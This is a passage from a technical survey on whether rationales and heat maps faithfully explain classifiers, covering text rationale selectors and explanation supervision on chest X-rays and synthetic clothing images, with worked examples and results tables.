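A selector trained on human rationales can still base its choices on words it doesn't show. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. Suppose "Iran" predicts unfavourable labels better than "disappointed" does in the training data, since people also write "not disappointed". The selector learns not to show "Iran" because annotators wouldn't mark it as a reason. But if it selects "disappointed" only when "Iran" has already pointed to an unfavourable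 label, "disappointed" becomes a reliable signal for the classifier. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label, but a user would see only "disappointed", which looks like a sensible reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such signals in trained models by predicting each model's labels from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On a large set of film reviews, these predictions were correct 69 per cent of the time for Lei and colleagues' model and 54 per cent for FRESH, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They acknowledge that the classifiers may not use this information. Positions could also predict labels simply because of how reviews are written, for example if critics tend to put praise and complaints in different parts of a review.

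Zheng and colleagues tested whether people can understand how a selector chooses. They replaced single words with synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and considered only cases where the label stayed the same. The selection still changed in 23 per cent of cases for a model of Lei and colleagues' design and in 34 per cent for a newer one. In the newer model, more than 70 per cent of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give. The selectors are evidently hard to predict, but this doesn't prove that they pass on labels. If several phrases in a review would each be enough to classify it, it may not matter which one the selector picks.

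Researchers have proposed several remedies. According to *Invariant Rationalization* (2020), Yu and colleagues raised the problem in 2019 and added a third network that predicts the label from the unselected words. Training penalizes the selector when this network predicts correctly, so the selector has to include all the evidence. Zheng and colleagues reply that a selector could do so and still add its signal of one or two opening words.

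*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) trains selectors to pick text that supports a class, both from texts that belong to the class and from texts that don't. If one selector used a comma to signal the class, the selector for texts outside the class could pick a comma just as easily, so the signal would be useless. This argument works for meaningless symbols, but it is weaker when the selector picks a word that is real evidence, such as "disappointed", for another reason.

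*Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) argues that human rationales reduce a selector's reliance on shortcuts. They discourage codes made of commas or opening words, since people don't mark those, but they wouldn't prevent the Iran example. FRESH doesn't train the first network on the second one's success, so training doesn't encourage a code. The word scores may still reflect the first network's own decision, and Jain and colleagues admit that they can't readily say why FRESH selected a particular rationale.

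### Classifying from the full text after all

Jacovi and Goldberg would reverse the order of selection and prediction. The model first classifies the full text, then searches for a passage that should get the same label on its own, and checks that it does. The selector can't influence the decision, because it has already been made. However, this order no longer guarantees that the rest of the text had no effect, so the passage is presented only as support for the label. Zheng and colleagues prefer selection before prediction, and object that a model may give arbitrary results on a text with words missing.

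Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, also classify from the full text. They criticize select-then-predict models for the noisy training, interlocking and hidden decisions described above, and for losing accuracy and matching human rationales poorly. They add that a single selection can't show which words support which class.

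Their model reads the text once and produces both a label and, for every class, a score between 0 and 1 for each word. To train the scores, it makes two altered copies of the text and classifies both. One copy fades out the low-scoring words by blending their vectors with an uninformative one, and the other fades out the high-scoring words in the same way. Training adjusts the scores so that the first copy leads to the correct label and the second doesn't. It doesn't teach the model to classify the copies better, so the rationales have to adapt to the classifier rather than the reverse.

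The table gives their results on film reviews. The first model learned from human rationales.

| Model | Label F1 | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human rationales | 0.980 | 0.626 | 0.638 | 0.001 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | 0.930 | 0.508 | 0.210 | −0.024 |
| Self-training | 0.975 | 0.544 | 0.851 | −0.029 |

Training on human rationales gave the best agreement with people, while self-training scored better on both measures of faithfulness. The comparison favours self-training because, like *REFER*, it optimizes nearly the same quantities that the two measures test. It is also unfair to Lei and colleagues' design, where a low comprehensiveness score may only mean that a review repeats its opinion outside the selected text, even though the classifier never used the repetition. Brinner and Zarrieß say that their scores do not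 fully describe the model's reasoning. Since their classifier reads the whole text, the evidence for its faithfulness has to come from such tests.

### RA-CNN with only three sentences

RA-CNN could become a select-then-predict model with a small change. It would keep the three sentences with the highest weights, set all other weights to zero, and be retrained on the shortened documents. Training wouldn't need random sampling because the sentence classifier already ranks the sentences.

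The resulting guarantee would be stronger than FRESH's. Deleting an unselected word can change what FRESH selects, because its scoring network reads the whole text. In RA-CNN each weight depends only on its own sentence, so deleting every undisplayed sentence would not change the selection, the label or its probability, and the sufficiency score would be exactly zero for every document. A sentence about Iran also could not cause the network to select a different sentence containing "disappointed". If both words were in the same sentence, however, "Iran" could still determine the label while the reader noticed "disappointed".

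In the earlier example, the low-weight sentence with the director's name would have an effect after the cut only if its weight rose into the top three, and then the user would see it. The contributions of the three displayed sentences would add up to the whole margin.

Accuracy would probably fall, because some documents can't be classified correctly from only three sentences. Suppose a film review has three sentences of praise, each with a weight of 0.95 and a margin of 2.0 on its own, and eight complaints, each with a weight of 0.90 and a margin of −1.5. The weighted sum over all the sentences is 5.70 − 10.80 = −5.10, which is clearly unfavourable. With only the three highest-weighted sentences, the sum is 5.70, and the network classifies the review as favourable.

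In the invented trial report, the cut would leave the sentence about the computer and two ordinary sentences. The margin would change from −0.49 to 1.88, and the rating would change from high or unclear risk to low risk, which would have a probability of 0.87. The label would agree with the quotation, but it could still be wrong if the 297 removed sentences contained real evidence.

Reports with no information about the question would be a bigger problem. Three ordinary sentences from such a report would give a margin of about −0.02, which means nearly even odds, although Cochrane's reviewers would often rate the trial as unclear. Adding a constant to the last layer would help. With a constant of −1, this report would get a probability of 0.74 for high or unclear risk, and the report with the computer sentence would still get 0.71 for low risk. The program could then show the user a message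 that it had found no evidence and used its default.

The closest published figures for the loss come from transformers. On film reviews, Glockner and colleagues' model lost 4.3 points when it used only one sentence, even with human rationales, and FRESH lost about one point when it kept 30 per cent of the words. Three sentences are about 9 per cent of a review, so a loss between those figures is a reasonable guess. A loss of 4.3 points would take RA-CNN from 90.4 to about 86 per cent, below Doc-CNN. The loss on trial reports is harder to predict, because three sentences are only 1 per cent of the text. Training both versions on the same data would also show how much of RA-CNN's accuracy depends on sentences it doesn't show to users.

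## Human rationales for image classifiers

A photograph has no sentences, so an image classifier can't weight them as RA-CNN does. Someone who marks a rationale on an image draws a box around the relevant region or traces its outline. The result is a mask, a grid with 1 for every pixel inside the region and 0 for every pixel outside it. A common way to train on such masks is explanation supervision. The program computes a heat map, an estimate of how much each part of the image influenced the classification, and compares it with the mask. Training then minimizes

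L = L_prediction + λ L_explanation

The first term measures errors in the predicted label. The second grows as the heat map differs more from the mask, and λ sets the weight of this second term.

RA-CNN uses the sentence weights to compute the label. A heat map is an estimate that a separate program derives from the network, and the network would give the same label without it. Training can improve the heat map only by changing the network's parameters. Those changes may make the network rely on the marked region, or they may alter the heat map while barely changing the network's decisions.

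### Grad-CAM on a small grid

An image CNN resembles Kim's text network, but its filters slide across the image in two directions, and it has many layers, each processing the output of the one before. Each filter in the last layer produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds in each part of the image. Many networks then average each feature map and score each class with a weighted sum of the averages.

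Grad-CAM combines the feature maps into one heat map for a chosen class. It first calculates how much the class score *z* would change if a number in feature map F_k rose slightly, and averages the result over all *h* × *w* cells:

γ_k = (1 / hw) Σ_ij ∂z / ∂F_k(i, j)

It then multiplies each feature map by its γ_k, adds the maps together and replaces negative values with zero:

H(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k γ_k F_k(i, j))

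Suppose a network that looks for pneumonia in a chest X-ray has three filters, each producing a 3 by 3 feature map. The first filter responds to cloudy lung tissue, and its map has 10 in the centre cell and 5 in the cells directly to the right and directly below. The second responds to a metal marker that the hospital placed in the top left corner, and its map has 10 in that corner. The third responds to clear lung tissue, and its map has 10 in the bottom left corner. All other cells are 0.

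If the class weights for pneumonia are 0.9, 1.8 and −0.9, the score is 0.9 × 20/9 + 1.8 × 10/9 − 0.9 × 10/9 = 3. Each cell makes up a ninth of its map's average, so the values of γ_k are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1. This gives the following heat map:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 (−1.0 before the last step) | 0.5 | 0 |

The marker has the highest value. If this hospital treats most of the pneumonia patients in the training data, the marker helps predict the label even though it is not a sign of disease. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

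In a network of this kind, the values before the last step add up exactly to the score, like the sentence contributions in RA-CNN. But the last step hides evidence against the label, here the clear tissue. The cells are also less independent than RA-CNN's sentences. With three-by-three filters, a cell in the first layer depends on three by three pixels, one in the second on five by five, and one in the third on seven by seven. Deep networks also shrink the grid between layers, so a cell in the last feature map may depend on most of the image. The value in the centre cell could contain information about the marker in the corner, much as a word's vector in a BiLSTM can contain information from the whole review.

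### Ways to penalize a heat map

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalized gradients, calculated for pixels instead of word vectors. Let A_d be 1 for every pixel *d* that should not matter and 0 for the rest, and let p_k be the probability of class *k*. The penalty for one image is

L_explanation = Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

Ross and colleagues' loss function discourages large gradients outside the rationale but doesn't require large ones inside, because a confident network can have small gradients even for relevant pixels. They cite RA-CNN as earlier work on human rationales, but object that such methods either suit only one kind of data or don't fully connect producing explanations with constraining them.

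Another penalty measures the share of the heat map's total that lies outside the mask *M*:

L_explanation = 1 − Σ_ij H(i, j) M(i, j) / Σ_ij H(i, j)

Suppose a radiologist's box covers the four cells at the lower right of the example grid. These cells contain 2.0 of the grid's 4.0 units of heat, so the penalty is 0.5. If training removes the heat from the marker, the penalty drops to zero.

A third approach compares the heat map with the whole mask. The penalty can be, for example, 1 minus their cosine similarity, where the cosine similarity is 1 if the two grids have the same proportions. In the example, this penalty is 0.57 with the marker's heat and 0.18 without it, even though all the remaining heat is inside the box. To bring it to zero, the network would have to produce equal heat in all four cells of the box, including the bottom-right cell, which contains no cloudy tissue. A rectangle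 around an irregular patch of disease nearly always includes healthy tissue, so this penalty can push a network to treat healthy tissue as evidence of disease. A precise outline would reduce the problem but takes longer to draw.

In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) compared penalties, heat-map methods and networks on two large collections of everyday photographs. They favour the "Energy loss", which rewards the share of heat inside the box drawn around an object. It focused the heat clearly on the objects, even though the boxes also contained background. They also tested training with boxes on as few as 1 per cent of the images.

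### Why a better heat map may not change behaviour

Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining the explanations should change the behaviour too. However, one can easily construct cases where the explanations are not faithful.

Suppose a marker's brightness is 0 when it is absent and 1 when it is present. The network adds nothing to the pneumonia score when the brightness is below 0.4 and adds 2 when it is above 0.6, with a smooth rise in between. A slight change in brightness has no effect at either 0 or 1, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero, even though covering the marker would lower the score by 2.

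A penalty on Grad-CAM can fail in a different way. In the example grid, the class weight for the marker filter could fall to zero while earlier layers learned to pass information about the marker to the centre cell. If the first filter's value in that cell rose from 10 to 30 whenever the marker was present, the marker would still add 2 to the score, even though all the heat would lie inside the radiologist's box.

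These examples show what a network could learn, but ordinary training might more easily lead it to stop using the marker. Researchers therefore have to test the network's behaviour separately, for instance by removing the marker and checking whether the labels change.

### Chest X-rays with radiologists' boxes

Medical images suit explanation supervision because radiologists have already drawn boxes on many of them. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) used VinDr-CXR, a public collection of more than 18,000 chest X-rays. They adapted a pretrained CNN, DenseNet-121, to seven yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing an enlarged heart, and trained 224 versions with different losses and penalty strengths.

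As the penalty grew stronger, median test accuracy stayed about the same, the mean fell slightly, and results varied more between diseases. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the best validation accuracy was about one point lower with supervision than without.

A stronger penalty put a larger share of the total heat inside the boxes, but left more boxes with almost no heat. It also reduced the share of the hottest half of the map that fell inside the boxes. The published penalty is 1 minus that share, so a stronger penalty should have increased it. The formula may partly explain this result because it counts cells above a cutoff. A slight change in the network usually leaves the count unchanged, so training would have no gradient to follow unless the program used a smoother version.

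Faruqui and Dubey describe the better overlap as "spatial faithfulness". They measured agreement with radiologists' boxes, which is plausibility.

Their next study, *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026), trained networks to recognize 14 abnormalities at once. It used 15,000 images from the same collection, 1,500 of them for testing. Each abnormality has its own heat map, which the program compares only with the boxes for that abnormality. Otherwise the network could avoid the penalty for an enlarged heart by highlighting fluid elsewhere in the chest.

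The penalty is the share of strong heat outside the boxes, where "strong" means at least half the maximum. In the example grid, only the marker's 2.0 and the centre cell's 1.0 would count as strong, so the penalty would be 0.67. Faruqui and Dubey chose not to compare the heat map with the whole box because that would teach the network to spread its evidence over healthy tissue.

The table compares networks trained without the penalty to those trained with it at full strength. EfficientNet-B1 is a CNN and the others are transformers. The F1 score pools the decisions about all 14 abnormalities.

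| Network | F1, without | F1, with | Share of heat in boxes, without | Share of heat in boxes, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.690 | 0.692 | 0.140 | 0.625 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.617 | 0.654 | 0.052 | 0.551 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.632 | 0.618 | 0.060 | 0.403 |
| Swin-B | 0.683 | 0.699 | 0.095 | 0.570 |

F1 is more informative than accuracy here because 1,060 of the test images show none of the abnormalities. A classifier that always predicted "none" would get 71 per cent of the images entirely right.

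Even the weakest penalty, a tenth of full strength, raised EfficientNet-B1's share of heat in the boxes to 0.553. The heat map therefore changed a lot while classification barely changed. The network may have found equally good evidence inside the boxes, or it may have kept using much of the old evidence while only its heat map changed. The F1 scores can't distinguish between these possibilities, and because each version was trained only once, the small differences in F1 may be due to chance.

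Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM both for training and for measuring the overlap, and they state that the improvement doesn't establish causal faithfulness. Neither of their studies tested the networks on X-rays from another collection, where a shortcut might stop working. Supervision helped least with boxes much smaller than one Grad-CAM cell. In one example, Swin-B's heat map for an enlarged heart spread onto the blank border around the X-ray.

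### Learning the masks as well

Drawing masks is laborious, so Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, used a second network to produce them. Their method, ALIGN, trains this "masker" together with a ResNet classifier. It resembles explanation supervision, but its masks are not human rationales.

The masker learns to keep the part of the image from which the classifier can recognize the correct label and to leave out the rest. If *m* is the mask and f_y the probability of the correct label, the masker tries to bring

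f_y(image × m) − f_y(image × (1 − m))

close to 1. Further penalties keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier in turn learns to predict the label and to match its Grad-CAM heat map to the whole mask. Training alternates between the two, after an initial period in which only the classifier learns.

The table gives results for four collections of photographs with the same five classes. Sufficiency (lower is better) and comprehensiveness are in percentage points.

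| Collection | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, ALIGN | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, ALIGN | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.35 | 86.91 | 17.18 | 15.08 | 15.64 | 16.66 |
| LabelMe | 80.80 | 80.23 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 15.21 | 13.32 |
| Caltech101 | 99.73 | 99.98 | 33.71 | 4.71 | 2.22 | 2.81 |
| SUN09 | 80.87 | 82.54 | 29.42 | 20.75 | 11.20 | 12.54 |

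The faithfulness scores mostly improve, though the gains in comprehensiveness are small. As with *REFER*, the training objective resembles the faithfulness test. The masker is trained to select regions that are sufficient for the classifier's prediction and whose removal affects it, and the classifier is trained to make its heat map match those regions.

Hong and colleagues also trained on one collection and tested on another. ALIGN beat the ordinary network in 8 of the 12 combinations and was 1.3 points more accurate on average across all 12, but the results varied widely. ALIGN raised accuracy on Caltech101 from 90.0 to 96.6 per cent when the network was trained on LabelMe, but lowered it from 73.4 to 65.8 per cent when the network was trained on SUN09.

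Inaccurate masks can lower a classifier's accuracy. Hong and colleagues replaced the learned masks with outlines from SAM, a general program for dividing images into objects, which sometimes outlined a dog's surroundings instead of the dog. In their table, training with these fixed masks gave lower accuracy than training without an explanation loss on all four collections, by 0.1 to 2.7 points, although they write that the fixed masks did better.

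### Experiments in which supervision reduced shortcuts

The evidence for explanation supervision comes from tests where the shortcut stops working. Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their small network, which had no convolutional layers, had 96 per cent accuracy on ordinary digits but only 55 per cent on the test images with squares. Applying the gradient penalty to the squares restored accuracy to about the ordinary level. Since the shades were useless in the test, the network must have learned to rely on the digits.

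In a second experiment, two rules predicted the label equally well, one about the corners of the image and one about its top row. The network always learned the corner rule until Ross and colleagues penalized gradients in the corners, which made it learn the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 50 if every training step included some of them. But they identified the learned rule from the gradients, which the penalty directly alters, so the digit experiment is better evidence of a change in behaviour.

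Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) ran similar tests on X-rays with the CNN ResNet-18 in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. In one dataset, the task was to recognize an enlarged heart in images from two sources. About 90 per cent of the sick patients in the training data came from the first source, and about 90 per cent of those in the test data came from the second. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the X-ray, where the sources differed visibly. In the other dataset, the task was to recognize pneumonia, with boxes around the affected areas. The shortcut was whether the X-ray passed through the patient from front to back or back to front.

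They compared several ways of using the masks:

- "Masked" training shuffles the pixels outside the mask, so the network never sees an intact background.
- ActDiff shows the network both the original image and a shuffled copy, and penalizes differences between the internal values they produce.
- GradMask penalizes gradients outside the mask, using the difference between the two class scores.
- The penalty of Ross and colleagues uses the gradients of the log probabilities.

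The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. A network that guesses scores 0.5. "Overlap" is the area that the hottest part of the gradient map shares with the mask, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
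| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, training on labels alone gave an AUC of 0.20, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the shortcut's correlation with the label was reversed in the test data. Most methods that used the masks reduced this effect. GradMask reached only 0.49, so it hadn't learned to recognize pneumonia under these conditions, but its improvement over training on labels alone suggests that it had largely stopped relying on the shortcut.

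The heat maps were a poor guide to these improvements. ActDiff had the best AUC for pneumonia, but its overlap was slightly below that of ordinary training. GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing. Masked training also raised AUC on both datasets while lowering overlap. Overlap and AUC did rise together on artificial images with one or two crosses. Viviano and colleagues came to doubt that heat maps can show whether a network has learned a shortcut.

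The experiments by Viviano and colleagues don't show whether the heat maps misrepresented what the networks used or the networks used misleading features inside the masks. The direction of an X-ray affects the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders, so a network could use that shortcut while relying only on pixels inside the mask. They also note that their datasets were small and the shifts between training and test data were large.

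The methods did worse than ordinary training when there was no shortcut to remove. On a version of the pneumonia data in which the X-ray's direction didn't predict the disease, ordinary training scored 0.76, ActDiff 0.60 and Masked training 0.50.

### A test that separates appearance from behaviour

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, designed an experiment to measure changes in behaviour and changes in explanations separately. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to recognize which of ten kinds of clothing each image showed. Because they built the images themselves, they had an exact mask of each object and could add shortcuts of three kinds:

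- a coloured square in the top left corner;
- a kind of background that tended to go with one kind of clothing;
- a colour tint over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the correct label in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of training images, depending on the version of the data, and a clean version had no shortcut. Each version had 20,000 training images, and there were two test sets of 5,000 images. In one test set, the shortcut was as reliable as in training. In the other, it was random and matched the label in only 10 per cent of images, so a network that relied on it would lose accuracy.

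The networks were a ResNet18, trained from scratch, and a pretrained transformer. Dembinsky and colleagues compared four ways of using the masks, all adapted from an earlier method called VisFIS:

- Object-only training adds copies of the images in which a uniform colour replaces everything except the object. (The paper calls this "Sufficiency", but it is a training method rather than the test of that name.)
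- Object-removed training covers the object and teaches the network to give all ten classes equal probability.
- The outside penalty discourages heat outside the mask.
- The whole-mask penalty rewards cosine similarity between the heat map and the mask.

The first two methods change the training images, and only the last two supervise the network's explanations. Object-removed training is a stricter version of Zaidan and colleagues' contrast copies, because the network's prediction must become completely uncertain rather than just less confident.

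For each method, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five penalty strengths with five training runs each and chose the strength that gave the best accuracy with random shortcuts. They then asked four questions about the chosen networks.

They first measured accuracy with random shortcuts. Object-only training improved it most clearly, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. It helped most with the coloured square and with backgrounds that strongly predicted the label. The two heat-map penalties raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. No method helped noticeably on the clean images, and gains were small where the shortcut was weak.

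To see what the networks relied on, the researchers then tested them on images that contained only the object or only the shortcut. They subtracted accuracy on the shortcut images from accuracy on the object images, so a network with 60 per cent accuracy on objects and 90 per cent on shortcuts would score −30 points. Object-only training again produced the most reliable shift towards the object, while the heat-map penalties had smaller and less consistent effects.

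Third, Dembinsky and colleagues tested whether the explanations looked better by computing heat maps in six ways and measuring how much of the heat fell on the object. The heat-map penalties increased this share the most, by up to 14 percentage points on average, while object-only training increased it modestly. The improvement was clearest in heat maps based on gradients, which the penalties also used during training. It was weaker in LIME and other methods that hide parts of the image and measure how the prediction changes. If the networks had simply shifted to relying on the object, we would expect a more even improvement across all six kinds of heat map.

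Finally, they tested faithfulness by replacing pixels with an average colour in *n* steps. One series began with the pixels the heat map ranked highest, and another began with the lowest. Let M_i be 1 if the network still gives its original label after step *i* of the first series and 0 if not, and let L_i be the same for the second series. The score is

Σ_i (L_i − M_i) ((n − i + 1) / n)³

With four steps, the factors are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02, so the early steps count most. If removing the highest-ranked pixels changes the label at the first step, but removing the lowest-ranked ones leaves it unchanged for two steps, the score is 1.42. A ranking unrelated to the network's decisions would score about zero on average.

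No method improved this faithfulness score consistently. The heat-map penalties raised it in some cases, mainly for gradient-based heat maps of the ResNet18. Object-only training often lowered it. When backgrounds matched the label 95 per cent of the time, object-only training improved accuracy and reliance on the object, but faithfulness fell for all six kinds of heat map.

### What the fall in faithfulness means

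The most puzzling result came from combining all four methods on images where the coloured square matched the label 95 per cent of the time. The ResNet18 became more accurate with random shortcuts, relied more on the object and less on the square, and its heat maps concentrated more on the object. Yet faithfulness fell across the heat-map methods. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heat maps shifted towards the object more than the network's behaviour did, and so understated its remaining reliance on the square.

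The ordinary network relied heavily on the square, so a heat map that highlighted the square could be faithful. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't mean that a network uses good evidence.

The score also has a weakness when used to compare networks with different training. Object-only training replaces the background of many images with a uniform colour, and the faithfulness test also replaces pixels with a uniform colour. A network trained on such images might keep its label for longer as important pixels are replaced, which would lower the score even if the heat map ranked the pixels correctly. Dembinsky and colleagues repeated the test with random noise instead of the uniform colour and reached similar conclusions, so this is unlikely to explain the whole result. But the score still depends on both how well the heat map ranks pixels and how easily the network's label changes.

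The researchers chose the penalty strength using images in which the shortcut was random. A developer who doesn't know about a shortcut has no such images, so supervision might help less in practice than in the experiment. The researchers report that choosing the strength by reliance, plausibility or faithfulness instead could change which method looked best, but that gains on one measure still didn't reliably bring gains on the others.

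The results may also not apply widely, because the images were artificial, with exact masks and known shortcuts. The penalties used only one kind of gradient map during training, and another might have had a stronger effect on behaviour. The combined method reused the strength that worked best for each part, without a search for the best combination, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The transformer results were consistent with the same general conclusions, although the transformer started out more accurate and had less to gain.

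Dembinsky and colleagues think explanation supervision can work well when the rationale has a causal basis, as in research on cracks in metal where the target heat maps came from the physical stress around the crack's tip. But they object to treating a match with human rationales as proof that the reasons for the network's predictions have changed.

In both their study and that of Viviano and colleagues, the methods that most improved accuracy under a changed shortcut either altered the training images or compared the network's responses to an original image and an altered copy. Removing the background removes the shortcut, while a penalty on the heat map leaves it in the image and relies on an estimate of whether the network is using it. This advantage depends on separating the shortcut from the object, so object-only training did little against the colour tint, which also covered the clothing.

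### An image network built like RA-CNN

The penalty could be more reliable if an image CNN treated patches of the picture as RA-CNN treats sentences. It would encode each patch separately and add up the patches' contributions to the score, with weights that didn't depend on the other patches. The heat map would then show each patch's exact contribution. A penalty on contributions outside the mask would limit how much those patches could affect the score on the training images, because a marker in the corner of an X-ray, for example, couldn't pass information to the patch in the centre.

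Javed and colleagues' networks come close to this design, but their patch weights depend on one another. Encoding patches separately would make it harder to recognize anything larger than a patch, such as an enlarged heart. It would also offer little protection against a colour tint, which appears in every patch, including those inside the mask.
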